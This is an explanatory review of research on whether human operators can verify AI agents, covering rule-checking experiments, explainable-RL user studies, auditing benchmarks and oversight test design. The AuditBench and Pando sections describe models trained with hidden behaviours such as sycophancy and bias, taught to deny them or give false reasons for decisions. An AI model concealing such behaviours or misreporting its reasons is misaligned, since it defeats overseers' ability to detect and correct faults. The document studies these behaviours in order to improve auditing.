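The scores exclude eight people who quit the experiment and four who thought aloud. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly. The groups were small, so a modest benefit is still possible. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between the control group and the feedback group runs from −6 to +16 points. Constructing runs nearly doubled the time people spent, so extra effort alone does not solve the problem. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy between 60% and 70% unacceptable for most practical uses of automation.

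Feedback did make the work less frustrating. Of the 14 people who said they were confused or frustrated, eight had constructed runs without feedback and only one with it. Feedback also kept participants from relying on runs the rules did not allow. Without it, 34% of runs broke the rules, sometimes by a single time step and sometimes because the participant had ignored part of the formula.

The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear in this experiment, as the validity of a rule set had no significant effect on accuracy. That may be because the experiment had far fewer answers to analyse (430 against 1,860), or because it used a different game and different answer options. The evidence for the bias is still fairly strong, since a separate study also found it in programmers, but it may not appear in every task.

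### Why good examples can mislead

Let φ be the rule set. The two possible judgements are

valid: every run that satisfies φ is acceptable

invalid: at least one run satisfies φ and is not acceptable.

A single losing run that follows the rules proves that a rule set is invalid, but a few winning runs cannot prove that it is valid. If an agent can move in four directions at each of 30 steps, there are 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible sequences of moves. The rules exclude many of them but usually leave far too many to check one by one, so people have to reason about whole classes of runs, such as all those that pass close to a red player.

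Hurley and colleagues found that, in the group without feedback, the ability to follow the rules helped with valid rule sets but seemed to hurt with invalid ones. For valid sets, people who answered correctly were more likely to have constructed runs that followed the rules, whereas for invalid sets, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have done so.

A bad rule set usually allows some wins and some losses. A participant who understands the rules can therefore construct three genuine wins, see nothing wrong and wrongly answer "valid". The examples are correct, but they draw attention to the part of the rules that works. Other participants reached the right verdict from a run that the rules did not allow, so their evidence did not support it.

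An operator can make the same mistake with the rule that the agent must not lower the cooling while a rack is hot. They might imagine three nights on which a rack heats up, the agent raises the cooling and the temperature falls. All three follow the rule, but so does a night on which a fan fails and the agent only holds the cooling steady. To think of that night, the operator has to look for cases that go badly instead of confirming that the agent can behave well.

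One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If it could not get caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. These checks cover both the safety and the liveness side of the rules. Six participants mentioned both sides in some form.

### Why the two scores are not comparable

The average score was 45% in the first experiment and 65% across the three groups in the second. The task changed between the experiments, so the higher average does not show that people had become better at it.

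| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols in a rule set | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Formats | Formula, English text or tree | Formula |
| People scored | 62 | 43 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The second experiment offered only two answers, so participants no longer had to say why a rule set was invalid. It also had a simpler goal and excluded the people who gave up, but its formulas were longer. These differences push the score in opposite directions, and nobody can separate their effects afterwards.

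The second experiment also provides little evidence about who is good at the task. If everyone had a 65% chance of judging each of the ten cases correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in their scores, which is what the researchers observed. An organisation that wanted to identify its best reviewers would need to test them on many more cases.

### From grid games to a control room

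Both experiments used small grids with opponents that stood still. Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures predict how well people would check a real robot. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those of any real system. Longer rules would presumably be harder to judge, although length had no significant effect within either experiment.

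The participants were also new to the task and had only one session to learn it. Studies that show strong benefits from active learning often last a semester or more, so practice over several weeks might help operators even though an hour of constructing runs did not.

More importantly, neither experiment tested domain experts. A cooling engineer knows that fans fail and may think of the dangerous night immediately. But familiarity can also mislead experts. Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people trained in Z, another formal language, were more likely to reason informally when a rule mentioned real things. An engineer might similarly assume that "do not lower the cooling" also requires raising it, because any sensible colleague would raise it.

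The incentives and the share of faulty cases were also unusual. Participants earned $0.67 for each right answer in the first experiment and $2 in the second, while a data centre operator could lose their job over a wrong approval. Half of the rule sets in the first experiment were invalid. Operators who have seen twenty sound agents in a row may expect the next to be sound, and nobody has measured how that expectation interacts with the affirmation bias.

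The task in the games also differs from some of the operators' work. Participants had to combine the rules with a map and predict the result, which resembles checking an outcome rule such as "a hot rack is back at 27 °C within 10 minutes". Comparing a line of a policy summary with an action rule is more direct. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud, the easier assertions tended to be those that the programmers could compare with the description clause by clause. Operators may therefore do better than the game scores suggest when the summary and the rule use the same terms, although they would still have to notice what both leave out.

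The clear goal of the games probably made the task easier. The researchers needed an exact definition of winning to mark the answers, and a computer could have used the same definition to check every rule set. Operators' goals, such as "keep the servers safe without wasting power", are often harder to define, and two engineers may disagree about which runs are acceptable.

### Claims of interpretability without tests

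These limits matter more because there are few other experiments to consult. Siu and colleagues searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support the claim, but none used that research to design its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on people other than the paper's own authors.

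Members of the same laboratory later extended the search to explainable AI in general. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers. They used search terms such as "end-user evaluation" to find papers that might include tests on people, then read those papers by hand. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 126 papers, or 0.7%, included tests of their explanations on people.

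The true share may be higher, because a paper can describe a user study without using the search terms. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that did include user studies, almost five times as many, but found that most of these studies were hard to reproduce and did not discuss their limitations. An operator who is told that a summary is interpretable should therefore ask how this was tested, who took part and what they had to do.

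### Remedies and whether they have worked

Siu says in MIT News that the results are no reason to stop using formal rules to explain behaviour to people. He and his colleagues propose changes to how people see the rules and how they learn to check them.

The simplest change is to translate the rules into a form that suits human readers, but the results so far are not encouraging. The English text in the 2023 experiment did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did the plain-language comments that Kaufman and Murali added to their assertions. When comments left out part of an assertion, programmers were less accurate than with exact comments, yet more confident than with no comment at all. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret LTL formulas with and without descriptions from a language model, and used the findings to revise the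 model's instructions. That study concerns the meaning of a formula, which is only the first step towards judging every run it allows.

Another proposal is to show example runs next to the rules. STL Debugger, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates runs for a formula so that the person writing it can see what it means. The researchers found the tool useful in their own work on driving scenarios, but they do not report a controlled test of it. The 2024 experiment comes closest to such a test, although its participants had to construct the examples themselves. Its results suggest that a few good runs could make a bad rule set look safe.

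Hurley and colleagues therefore suggest having a program show edge cases, which are runs that obey the rules but may violate their intent. They propose using STL's robustness value to find runs that only just satisfy the rules. This could help if a rule's limit is in the wrong place, but it can miss other faults. For example, a rule might require a hot rack to be back at 27 °C or below within 10 minutes, with readings every five minutes. A rack that goes from 29 to 28 to 26.9 °C and then stays cool satisfies this rule by only 0.1 degrees, while one that cycles through 29, 28 and 24 °C all night satisfies it by 3 degrees. The program would show the harmless run first, although the operator needs to see the cycling one.

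Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people to choose which of several rule sets is valid, so that they cannot simply approve a single set. No published experiment appears to have tested this on people. Roy and Huang avoid the difficulty of reading rules by asking people to judge single runs, but they have not yet tested their method with people.

Both teams recommend training people to find cases in which a system follows the rules and still does the wrong thing. They suggest studying people who already do this professionally, such as auditors, lawyers and compliance officers. Apparently nobody has run that experiment either. There is some evidence that people can learn the notation quickly. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants without training in logic learned to write simple temporal queries that retrieve video clips of an agent, and they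 improved with practice, although some struggled with constraints. Finding a clip that matches a description is much easier than ruling out every harmful run, so operator training would need plenty of practice with rule sets that look sound but are not.

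## How well people find faulty agents with explanations

In the experiments on STL rules, participants knew exactly which behaviour the rules allowed. Someone who has to approve a trained agent has less information, and must work out what the agent does wrong, or what goal it pursues, from whatever explanation the developer provides. Researchers study this task by training an agent with a known fault or goal, so they can check whether people's answers are correct.

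A study can measure how much an explanation helps by including a second group that receives everything except the explanation. Without that comparison, if 65% of people find a fault with an explanation's help, the explanation may have helped a great deal, or the fault may have been obvious to anyone who watched the agent. Some studies have no such group, so their results can only be compared with random guessing.

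### A contrast that exposes the fault

A counterfactual explanation can also be a picture of a state. If the policy π takes action a in state s, the counterfactual state s′ is a version of s with as little changed as possible, such that

π(s′) = a′ and a′ ≠ a.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson and colleagues, 2021) presents a neural network that draws counterfactual states for Atari games. One agent in the study played Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of aliens. The researchers had masked the pixels that show the ship's position, so the agent could not see it. According to *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), counterfactual states raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

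A plausible reason is that such pictures show this fault clearly. If the aliens change from one picture to the next but the ship never does, a viewer can infer that the ship's position doesn't affect the action. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), gives its end goal as a tool for acceptance testing by end users, which is close to what the data centre's operators are doing. It tested the pictures on 30 people. In a group that size, 57% would be 17 people and 90% would be 27.

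The cooling agent's fault would be harder to find this way, because that agent receives the temperature of every rack and goes wrong only when rack 36 is the only hot one. A counterfactual picture could reveal the fault, but somebody would have to choose a starting state with rack 36 at 30 °C, and the picture would have to show that a second hot rack makes the agent hold the cooling.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, compared the surroundings an agent met with those in which it would have done the right thing. Their agent learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The researchers trained a second model on the same records in reverse order to predict the previous state from the next one. Given the action a person wanted, this reverse model generates the earlier state in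 which the agent would have taken it.

The researchers tested the pictures on 70 people recruited online. The agent had to make coffee from a fictional recipe in a two-dimensional world similar to Minecraft. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the kitchen after training, and the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Everyone saw a video of the run and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture from the reverse model. To name the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

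| What the researchers changed | Right answers with the pictures | Right answers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference is large, and the group with pictures took no longer to answer. However, the researchers had trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so that any change would confuse it. A picture of the world the agent was suited to would look much like the original kitchen, so the task was close to spotting the difference between two images. The other 33 people had no picture of the original kitchen, and an ordinary screenshot from training might have helped them just as much.

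Operators could still use this result, because they can compare today's conditions with those the agent trained on. It is weaker evidence that people understood the policy. The scenario with the unnecessary object tests that understanding best, because the agent had learned to depend on something irrelevant to its task, much as a cooling agent might depend on the clock. Only 10 of the 37 people with pictures found that cause, compared with 1 of the 33 without.

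Operators make a similar comparison whenever the developer retrains the agent and they have to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people and an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants watched the agent and corrected its mistakes. A program then offered them a new policy, the one from a pre-trained set that agreed best with their corrections. They did this five times, and were warned in the instructions that an update could make the agent worse.

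The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups:

- 69 people only read that the agent had changed, and received every update automatically
- 62 watched the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections
- 76 watched both policies on a random board
- 73 watched both policies on the board where their scores differed most

The better policy was the one with the higher average score over 18 boards. By this measure, 65% of the updates in the first group were improvements, so approving every update would have been right about two times in three. People who saw the board with the largest difference correctly judged 72.7% of the harmful updates, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had given feedback on. If 35 of 100 updates are harmful, people would accept about 10 of them with the first display and about 20 with the second.

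This resembles the affirmation bias in the experiments on rules, and the participants had an extra reason to expect an improvement because they had made the corrections themselves. Watching the familiar board did help people judge whether the agent had improved on that particular board. When it had, 89.8% of their judgements were right, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the board with the largest difference.

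The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Several of the reported test statistics are too large for a test that counts each person once, so the tests must have treated each person's repeated choices as independent. Even so, a gap of 30 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The program needed an exact score for every run to pick the most revealing board. In the data centre, what the operators see would depend on which score the developer chose. Looking for the largest difference in electricity use might turn up a night when the new agent saves money, while looking for the largest difference in minutes above 27 °C would be more likely to turn up a night when it lets a rack overheat.

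### A question the explanation can answer

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify what an agent had learned to pursue. They trained four agents on the video game Ms. Pacman. They rewarded one for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly.

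The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose the agent's goal from the list of four. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training. The second used a graph and text to describe the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence about the agent's next action, and the fourth was an importance map of the screen. Participants also rated each kind from 1 to 5 on how easy it made the goal to identify and how well it helped them understand the goal.

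| Explanation | Right goal | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Importance map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sentence and the importance map explain a single action, which is rarely enough to identify a goal. An agent that moves left might be heading for a dot or running from a ghost.

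People's success with the graph of expected rewards depended on the agent's goal. They recognised the agent trained to die in 50.5% of cases, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. They averaged about 30% for the other three, which all expected positive rewards. The graph clearly showed whether an agent expected to gain or lose points by playing on, but this was enough to identify only the agent trained to die.

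With the other two explanations, people relied on what they thought an agent should do. Those who read about the next action chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100. About a third of those 144 answers were right. With the importance map, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, people most often identified the agent trained to die as one that eats dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for a goal differed from those that mattered to the network, so people misread the maps in a consistent way.

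The most successful explanation was a video of the agent in action, but the study had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show how much the video added beyond the game screen. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and better instructions might have raised the scores.

Recordings have to cover enough kinds of situation. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) had a program select short clips of key moments by several criteria, and asked people to judge what each agent could and could not do. According to Rachum and colleagues, the agents played Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river, and the researchers had built deficits into them. Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that people needed clips chosen by a variety of criteria to judge the agents' strengths and limitations correctly.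 Clips of the cooling agent's hottest moments would not show how it behaves when a sensor sticks at 22 °C.

The question closest to an operator's is whether an agent is safe. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) added two numbers to each node of the CAPS graph, the reward the agent could expect and its risk of breaking a safety limit. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, while an attacker forced it to take bad actions in some states. Some versions of the agent had a safety mechanism that could replace a dangerous action. The researchers tested the numbers alone, the graph alone, and the two together on 270 people, who had to say what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

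For agents without the safety mechanism, people answered 48% of the questions correctly with the risk estimates, 60% with the graph and 60% with both. Adding the risk estimates to the graph therefore did not help with the agents an operator most needs to recognise. For protected agents, the figures were 69%, 74% and 77%. The small advantage of showing both is uncertain, because the paper also reports graph results for each of the three protected agents (80%, 40.2% and 73.3%), and these average 64.5%, not 74%.

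Participants also chose the safer of two agents, only one of which was protected. Depending on the safety mechanism, 80% to 90% chose correctly with the graph, compared with 40% to 93% with the numbers without the graph. But every participant had watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, and no group saw only the videos, so the explanations may have contributed little to this choice.

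### The chance to ask

The developer chooses which questions a fixed explanation answers, and an operator may have others. ASQ-IT retrieves video clips that match simple temporal queries, so an operator could ask for every time a rack became hot and the agent then lowered the cooling. This query would retrieve the 6 faulty records among thousands, which a general summary would probably leave out. Amitai and Amir (2025) report in *ASQ-IT* that the tool helped people identify faulty behaviour. Its main limitation is that the user has to think of the right query, and an empty result shows only that the records contain no such event.

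In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) let people ask about an agent's predictions. The agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two sides buy buildings that produce troops to march on the enemy's bases. Before each purchase, the agent plans two steps ahead, predicting the results of various purchases by both sides and estimating its chance of winning in each case. These predictions form a search tree, which can contain more than a thousand predicted steps.

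Users write a rule about something that should never appear in the tree, and a program finds every place where it does. There are three types of rule:

- A state rule concerns a single predicted state. There cannot be troops of a certain type on the field, for example, if no building produces them.
- A transition rule compares a state with the one predicted to follow it. A base cannot regain health.
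- A symmetry rule compares a prediction with its mirror image. Swapping the top and bottom lanes of the map should swap the predicted results.

The developers tried the method on one game that the agent had lost. In 26,540 of the 103,520 predicted steps, the enemy's top base gained more than 5 points of health, which is impossible in the game. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against several opponents, so the developers could hardly have told from its results how poorly it had learned this basic fact.

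In a user study, seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course but had never seen the game used the tool for up to an hour and a half after a tutorial. They wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 to be sound, meaning that any violation was a real error in the agent's predictions. Another 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 rested on a wrong assumption about the game. About two thirds of the usable rules were not adapted from the tutorial's examples, and these uncovered flaws the developers had not known about. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about a few quantities going out of range, while another wrote 13 that covered ten kinds of error.

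People seem better at finding flaws this way than at judging what a set of rules allows, although the tasks are too different to compare scores directly. Here the person only has to know something that must be true, and the program does the searching. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the students found more flaws than they would have by watching games. Also, a wrong prediction matters only if it changes the agent's action.

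The method requires an agent that plans with states people can read. The cooling agent's network maps 40 readings directly to an action, so it has no predictions to inspect. If the data centre used a planning agent instead, an engineer could check whether it ever predicts that a hot rack will cool while its load rises and the cooling falls.

The evidence for letting people ask questions is weaker than the evidence for showing them a revealing contrast. Solomon and colleagues randomly assigned people to different contrasts and measured the effect. The best available evidence on questions comes from studies with different agents, tasks and participants.

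### Feeling of understanding and accuracy

As with SySLLM's text summaries, people's ratings in the Ms. Pacman study would be a poor guide for choosing an explanation. People rated their understanding almost equally for the video and for the sentence about the next action (3.56 and 3.50), but they identified the goal nearly twice as often with the video. Expected rewards received the lowest ratings but had the second-highest accuracy. People may have been rating how easy a sentence such as "the agent will move left" is to understand, instead of how well they understood the agent.

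Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With the sentence about the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of those 220 were right. Of the 48 answers in which they were very confident, 21% were right. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Confidence was therefore almost no guide to accuracy unless the explanation contained the answer, and an operator who has only the explanation cannot tell whether it does.

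In Solomon and colleagues' study, satisfaction with the three kinds of demonstration did not differ significantly. On one question, however, people who had watched the familiar board agreed more strongly than those who had watched the board with the largest difference that the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). They were right about that, but they also accepted far more harmful updates, so an explanation can make one thing clear and still leave a person overconfident about another.

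Ratings and accuracy sometimes improve together. In the coffee study, people who had the pictures were right more often, were more satisfied, and found the task less demanding. They also reported more trust, even though every agent they saw had gone wrong. Some of the questions were about "the tool", which they may have taken to mean the error report with its pictures. If they took it to mean the agent, the explanation made them trust the agent more by showing them clearly why it failed.

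### Questioning a language model or looking inside it

Unlike a cooling agent, an agent built on a language model can answer questions about itself. Its answers may be false, so researchers have also developed interpretability tools, which examine the numbers inside the model. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether these tools help an investigator more than questioning the model does. In both, the investigator is an AI program, so the results apply to human investigators only by analogy.

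In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 language models. For example, one model withheld information when users might harm animals, and another agreed with users even when they were wrong. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

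| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Starting many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second language model to write a wide range of prompts for questioning the model, and none uses the model's internal numbers. When the investigator had to write the prompts for the same techniques itself, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat alone.

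Interpretability tools helped with some models but not others. On the models that were easiest to investigate, the five interpretability tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, their average was almost 4 points lower than chat alone. In one case, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics turned up features about AI regulation. This helped the investigator discover a bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. With two of the questioning tools, the investigator discovered it in 15 of 16.

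Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text continuation tool, the investigator never used it. Attempts to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed false leads. The investigator could also misread correct evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator received summaries that described this directly but mistook it for flattery. The researchers acknowledge that a more capable investigator might make better use of the tools.

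In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what questioning a model could reveal. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of these. A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false reasons that named only information the tree did not use, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

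The investigator received ten examples of a model's decisions and had to predict its decisions in 90 other cases. Since each tree gave roughly as many yeses as noes, guessing would be right about half the time.

| What the investigator received besides the ten examples | Models trained to give true reasons | Models trained to give false reasons | Models with no such training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
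| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.3% |

The best interpretability tool was relevance patching, which traces a decision back through the model and scores each piece of information for its contribution. Circuit tracing, which maps the internal steps behind a decision, and most of the other tools did not help reliably. Asking for reasons worked best when the reasons were true, but relevance patching was better by more than 5 points when they were false. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either way, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

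Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision in that case. For the best possible investigator,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If I is 0.02 nats, a unit of information, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the examples and stated reasons already determine the decision, the gain is zero, even if the tool reveals a lot about how the model works. A study that credits an interpretability tool with finding a fault should therefore check whether people could also have found it by asking a few good questions.

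Most of the tools failed because their scores reflected something other than whether the hidden rule used a piece of information. In one of the three tasks, the researchers measured what made the scores vary. Whether the rule used the information accounted for 56% of the variation with relevance patching, but 2% with a common tool called the logit lens. Another 47% of the logit lens's variation came from which piece of information it was scoring. For instance, it might consistently give a car's colour a high score, whether or not the model used colour to decide.

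The two benchmarks differ in how freely the investigator can question the model. In AuditBench, it could ask anything, and varied prompting worked better than inspecting the model's internals. In Pando, it had ten random examples and could not ask for more. With only three examples, the advantage of relevance patching over examples alone grew to about 10 points for models that gave false reasons or were not trained to explain themselves, and it shrank as the number of examples increased.

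Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective. Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again.

The cooling agent is most like the Pando models that weren't trained to explain themselves. For those models, relevance patching was better at identifying which information the hidden rule used than at predicting decisions. The F1 score for naming the right information rose from 62% with examples alone to 78% with relevance patching. When the rule used four pieces of information, the score rose from 34% to 57%, although the investigator still predicted only 61% of the decisions correctly. A similar tool could help a cooling agent's developer decide which of the 40 readings to change first in an intervention test, even if nobody could work out the whole policy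 from the tool's scores.

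## Measuring the reliability of the operators' check

An organisation can test how reliable its operators' approval is before depending on it, by giving them agents whose faults the developer already knows and counting how often they decide correctly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) contrasts this kind of resource-intensive test with checklists, which are simple but may not work. The cooling agent example shows what a test on people would involve. As before, all figures for the data centre are invented.

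### A study with planted faults

The developer prepares a set of agents, most of them compliant and a known share with a planted fault. One faulty agent might lower the cooling when rack 36 is the only hot rack, and another might do so only at night. The agents without a planted fault also need thorough testing, because training may have given one of them a fault of its own. The study would then count an operator's correct rejection of that agent as an error.

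The participants should be the operators who will check the agents, with the summaries and time they will have in practice. In the Ms. Pacman study, Towers and colleagues removed people who got both comprehension questions wrong. That makes sense for comparing explanations, but a data centre that excludes such people from its study and still lets them approve agents will overestimate how reliable its check is.

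The developer assigns the operators at random to three groups, all of which watch the same recordings of each agent. One group also reads the summary. Another reads a plain description of the fault or, for a compliant agent, a statement that testing found none. Each operator approves or refuses the agent, says where the violation is if they refuse, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. The results might be:

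| What the operators receive | Compliant agents approved | Faulty agents approved |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 85% | 75% |
| Recordings and the summary | 80% | 60% |
| Recordings and a description of the fault | 98% | 5% |

The summary lowers wrong approvals by 15 percentage points, while knowing the fault lowers them by 70, so the summary provides about a fifth of the benefit of full information. If operators who knew the fault had still approved half of the faulty agents, they would have misunderstood the rule or thought that breaking it didn't matter, and a better summary would not have solved the problem.

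In an early study of this kind, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models that recognise animals in photos. Some models had planted bugs and one had none. Participants saw photos of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps of the parts of each photo that influenced the predictions. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

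One faulty model had learned to recognise the background instead of the animal. With two kinds of heat map, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound model. With the third kind, both models had a median of 3. Most participants said the faulty model's heat maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Operators may likewise notice something odd in a summary and approve the agent anyway, so researchers have to record their decision as well as what they noticed.

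*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a simpler design, in which people compare two models with similar performance and choose the one without the bug. This shows whether they can tell the models apart, but it gives no approval rates. Participants also know from the start that one of the models has a bug, while an operator reviewing a single agent doesn't know whether it has one.

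### Choosing what to measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that studies should measure what people can do with an explanation, because their opinions of it do not show whether it works. For people who check or debug an agent, they suggest five measures:

| Measure | Question about the cooling agent | Main weakness |
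|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it lower, hold or raise the cooling now? | People may guess it easily, and one action says little about a long run |
| Goal | Is it saving electricity or keeping the racks cool? | The developer must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to achieve in the next half hour? | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Which reading would have to change for it to hold instead of lower? | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing |
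| Time taken | How long does the operator need to answer? | Very noisy |

None of the five measures directly shows whether people can spot a broken rule. An operator who expects the cooling agent to hold or raise whenever a rack is hot would predict nearly all its actions correctly and still miss the fault at rack 36. The main result should therefore be the share of faulty agents that operators approve, and the other measures can help explain it. For example, if operators predict the next action well but miss the fault, they may have learned only the agent's usual behaviour.

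Response time is a weak substitute for measuring accuracy directly. In the Ms. Pacman study, people who took longer overall were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325. When Towers and colleagues compared response times for right and wrong answers to individual questions, they found a significant difference for only one of the four explanations.

Gyevnar and Towers would keep questions about confidence because researchers can compare the answers with the operators' accuracy. If operators are less confident when they wrongly approve an agent, the data centre can send low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer.

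### What an approval is worth

Let r be the share of compliant agents among those the operators will review, a the share of compliant agents they approve, and b the share of faulty agents they approve. By Bayes' rule,

P(compliant | approved) = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b).

Suppose 90% of agents are compliant. In a weak check, operators approve 80% of compliant agents and 60% of faulty ones, like the group with the summary. In a strong check, they approve 80% and 10%. For 1,000 agents, this gives:

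| | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant agents approved, out of 900 | 720 | 720 |
| Faulty agents approved, out of 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Probability that an approved agent is compliant | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 76% | 81% |

Passing the weak check raises the probability that an agent complies from 90% to only 92.3%. One in 13 approved agents is still faulty, compared with one in 73 after the strong check.

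The last row shows why a study should score compliant and faulty agents separately. An operator who approved every agent without checking it would be right 90% of the time, more often than an operator using either check, but would approve all 100 faulty agents.

The formula can also be written with odds:

odds after approval = odds before × a/b.

Before the check, the odds that an agent is compliant are 9 to 1. Approval in the weak check multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and approval in the strong check multiplies them by 8. However careful operators seem, their approval is no evidence of compliance if they approve faulty agents as often as compliant ones.

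A small study can't measure b precisely. If operators approve 2 of 20 faulty agents, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 1% to 32%. The probability that an approved agent is compliant could then be between about 96% and 99.8%, even if a is exactly 80%. The real uncertainty is larger when a few operators or faults account for many of the decisions.

An average can also hide a type of fault that every operator misses. For example, if two types of fault are equally common and operators approve 20% of the agents with one and all of the agents with the other, the average is 60%, the same as for the weak check. The developer should report b for each type of fault.

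### Ability and caution

Operators can reduce wrong approvals by getting better at telling agents that follow the rules from agents that break them, or by refusing more agents overall. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems.

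The theory assumes that each agent leaves the operator with some level of suspicion, and that the operator refuses the agent if this level is above a threshold. In the basic model, the levels for compliant and faulty agents form two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. To calculate it from a study, let H be the share of faulty agents the operators refuse and F the share of compliant agents they refuse. Then

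d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0.

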